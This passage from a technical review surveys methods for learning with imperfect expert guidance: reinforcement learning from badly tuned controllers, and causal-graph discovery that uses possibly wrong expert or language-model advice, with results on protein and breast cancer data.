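The third failure is the most relevant to misspecified knowledge. The researchers randomly scaled the expert's settings up or down during training to imitate a badly tuned controller. JSRL-training-time, which had the best aircraft score with the good expert, fell to −6,590. All its early experience came from the bad expert, and it then had to learn from that experience without further help. The learner with no expert scored −6,099, so the badly tuned expert seems to have been worse than none. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the JSRL score comes from runs of 300,000 steps and the other from runs of a million.

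EDGE, which the researchers recommend for this situation, scored −4,745, down from about 6,230 with the well-tuned expert after the same number of steps. It did better than JSRL-training-time, but both scores were far too low to be acceptable for flying the aircraft.

The methods ranked differently when errors appeared only once the policy was in use. On the aircraft task, Residual SAC scored lowest of the five methods under normal conditions, but it was the only one that kept a positive score when the researchers added a constant error to the expert's actions or noise to the learner's observations.

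From these results, Berthelot and colleagues recommend Residual SAC when the expert is nearly optimal or the policy will face noise in use, and JSRL-curriculum or EDGE when a failure ends the episode or the expert may be badly tuned. They measure the expert's quality as its score divided by that of a learner without an expert. On the aircraft task this gives a meaningless −78%, and the 50% they report is instead relative to the best learner. Their rule is a reasonable starting point, but it was derived from the same four simulations that support it and still needs testing on new tasks.

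All five methods need expert guidance to be available at any step of training. A controller or a written treatment protocol can provide it, but training can involve far more questions than a doctor could answer.

### Unreliable experts and causal graphs

Experts can answer a few dozen questions, and some of the most useful are about causes. A *causal graph* has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. With the right graph, someone building a model can see that asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients only because it led to intensive care. Programs can learn such graphs from data, but they often make mistakes when there are few records, so researchers have studied how to add expert opinions that may also be wrong.

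Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues (2025), in *From Guess2Graph*, warn that a false hard constraint does harm even with unlimited data, as in the model of the complication rate. Their alternative uses a common type of program that starts with a link between every pair of variables, tests whether two variables are still related when others are held fixed, and removes the link if they aren't. The expert influences only the order of the tests.

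With few records, some of these tests give the wrong answer, so the order in which links are tested can change the result. Each false link still in place adds tests that could wrongly remove a neighbouring true link, so it is best to remove false links first. The method, Guess2Graph, starts with the links that the expert doubts, but uses the data to determine whether to remove each one.

Given reliable tests, the program provably finds the right graph as the data grow, however bad the expert is. With limited data, its chance of getting every link right is on average no worse than with a random order, provided the expert is right about at least half the links. The proof assumes that the expert's mistakes are independent of each other, but experts who trained together may well share a mistaken theory and so get a whole group of links wrong.

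"No worse" is also only a comparison with the same program given a random order, which isn't necessarily the best alternative. Hiremath and colleagues had to redesign the standard program to make it respond more to the expert, which made it somewhat less reliable. On simulated data with 20 variables and 100 records, the redesigned version did better only when the expert was right about at least 70% of the links. On measurements of proteins in human cells, better advice raised its F1 score for finding links by more than 30 percentage points. Advice that was right less than half the time lowered the score by about 8%.

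A language model, Claude Opus 4.1, also served as the expert on the protein data, and the program then beat the standard methods by about 10 points. The result is curious for the debate about the bitter lesson because the expert was itself a product of general learning on a huge scale. However, the protein network is a famous test case, so the model's training data may have included the answer.

### Soft knowledge when the records are mostly blank

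*KG-SoftMAP* (Xu and Corter, 2026) gives each possible arrow a starting probability that depends on the expert's confidence. An arrow the expert fully believes in starts at 80% and one the expert doesn't mention starts at 1%, but the data can override either starting probability.

The amount of data needed to remove an expert's false arrow depends on how often the records include both of the variables it connects. For two yes-or-no variables with no other causes, and ignoring chance variation, the paper's formula implies that a false arrow with a starting probability of 80% disappears after about 16 records that contain both. If each record contains a random 40% of the variables, that takes about 100 records. If each contains 5%, it takes about 6,400. A database of 1,000 patients can therefore be too small to correct even one of the expert's mistakes.

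In the simulations, methods using only data found almost none of the true arrows when records were this sparse, while adding the expert's knowledge raised the F1 score for arrows to between 0.19 and 0.32. When at least 20% of the values were recorded, that score was between 0.44 and 0.97. Corrupting the knowledge lowered these scores gradually, and knowledge that contained no true arrows gave a score of 0.00.

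These results look better than they are because the simulated expert's knowledge included every true arrow and only a few false ones, which had low confidence. In a more realistic test, a language model acted as the expert and proposed arrows from neutral descriptions of the variables. For the protein network, 62% of its arrows were right and it found 76% of the true ones, for an F1 score of 0.68. After learning from records that were 40% complete, the program scored 0.72. On another network, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.66. Nearly all of the final score in both cases came from the language model's arrows rather than the data.

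### Confidence and what to ask

The model of the complication rate treated a guess as a number of extra cases. Björkman, Loría and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to causal arrows in *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery of Mixtures of Directed Acyclic Graphs*. They ask the expert for the probability that an arrow exists, then calculate how many imaginary observations would justify that answer.

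The conversion from stated confidence to equivalent observations is very sensitive near certainty. With one natural choice of starting belief, an expert who is 90% sure counts as having seen the arrow confirmed 8 times, and one who is 99% sure counts as having seen it 98 times. At 100%, the answer becomes a hard constraint that no data can change. Doctors who are about 90% sure but say "99%" to mean "almost always" would give their opinion about 12 times the weight they intended.

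In simulations with experts who were right 90% of the time, the learned graphs improved as the program asked more questions, and improved faster when it chose the questions it predicted would be most informative. The gains were smaller with less reliable experts.

Experts often know that one thing leads to another without knowing whether it does so directly. A doctor may be sure that smoking shortens life but not which part of the effect goes through heart disease. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) simulates an expert who can't tell direct effects from indirect ones. This mistake does less damage than some others because it lets extra arrows into the causal graph but doesn't block true ones, and the order of causes and effects remains correct. Builders may therefore get more reliable answers by asking experts about that order than by asking which effects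 are direct.

*Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) reports that about 40 well-chosen answers removed about 14 errors from a learned graph of the protein network, and that its method still worked when experts' mistakes followed a different pattern from the one it assumed. But the answers in the protein test came from the reference graph. The experts in all these studies of causal graphs were simulated, except for the language models, so the studies show what a program can do with answers of a given quality but not how good a real doctor's answers would be.

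### Evidence from patients' data

Björkman and colleagues also tried their method on a well-known breast cancer database of 569 cases, with 30 measurements of each. The program had to sort the cases into two groups without being told which tumours were malignant. The expert was again simulated, and its answers were right 90% of the time. With those answers, the program matched the true diagnoses better than any competing method, but without them it did only about as well as a standard statistical method.

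Studies with real clinicians have found smaller effects. In the prostate study, clinicians' constraints improved accuracy only in the smallest samples, roughly as the complication-rate model predicts for knowledge that is mostly right. The unaided expert's rules for the cancer patients' phone app predicted no visits, so they would not have been useful at any weight.

Such comparisons can also undervalue experts. An expert's correction can be an improvement even if it lowers accuracy on records from the hospital that supplied the training data, as the ventilator study and the asthma rule suggested.
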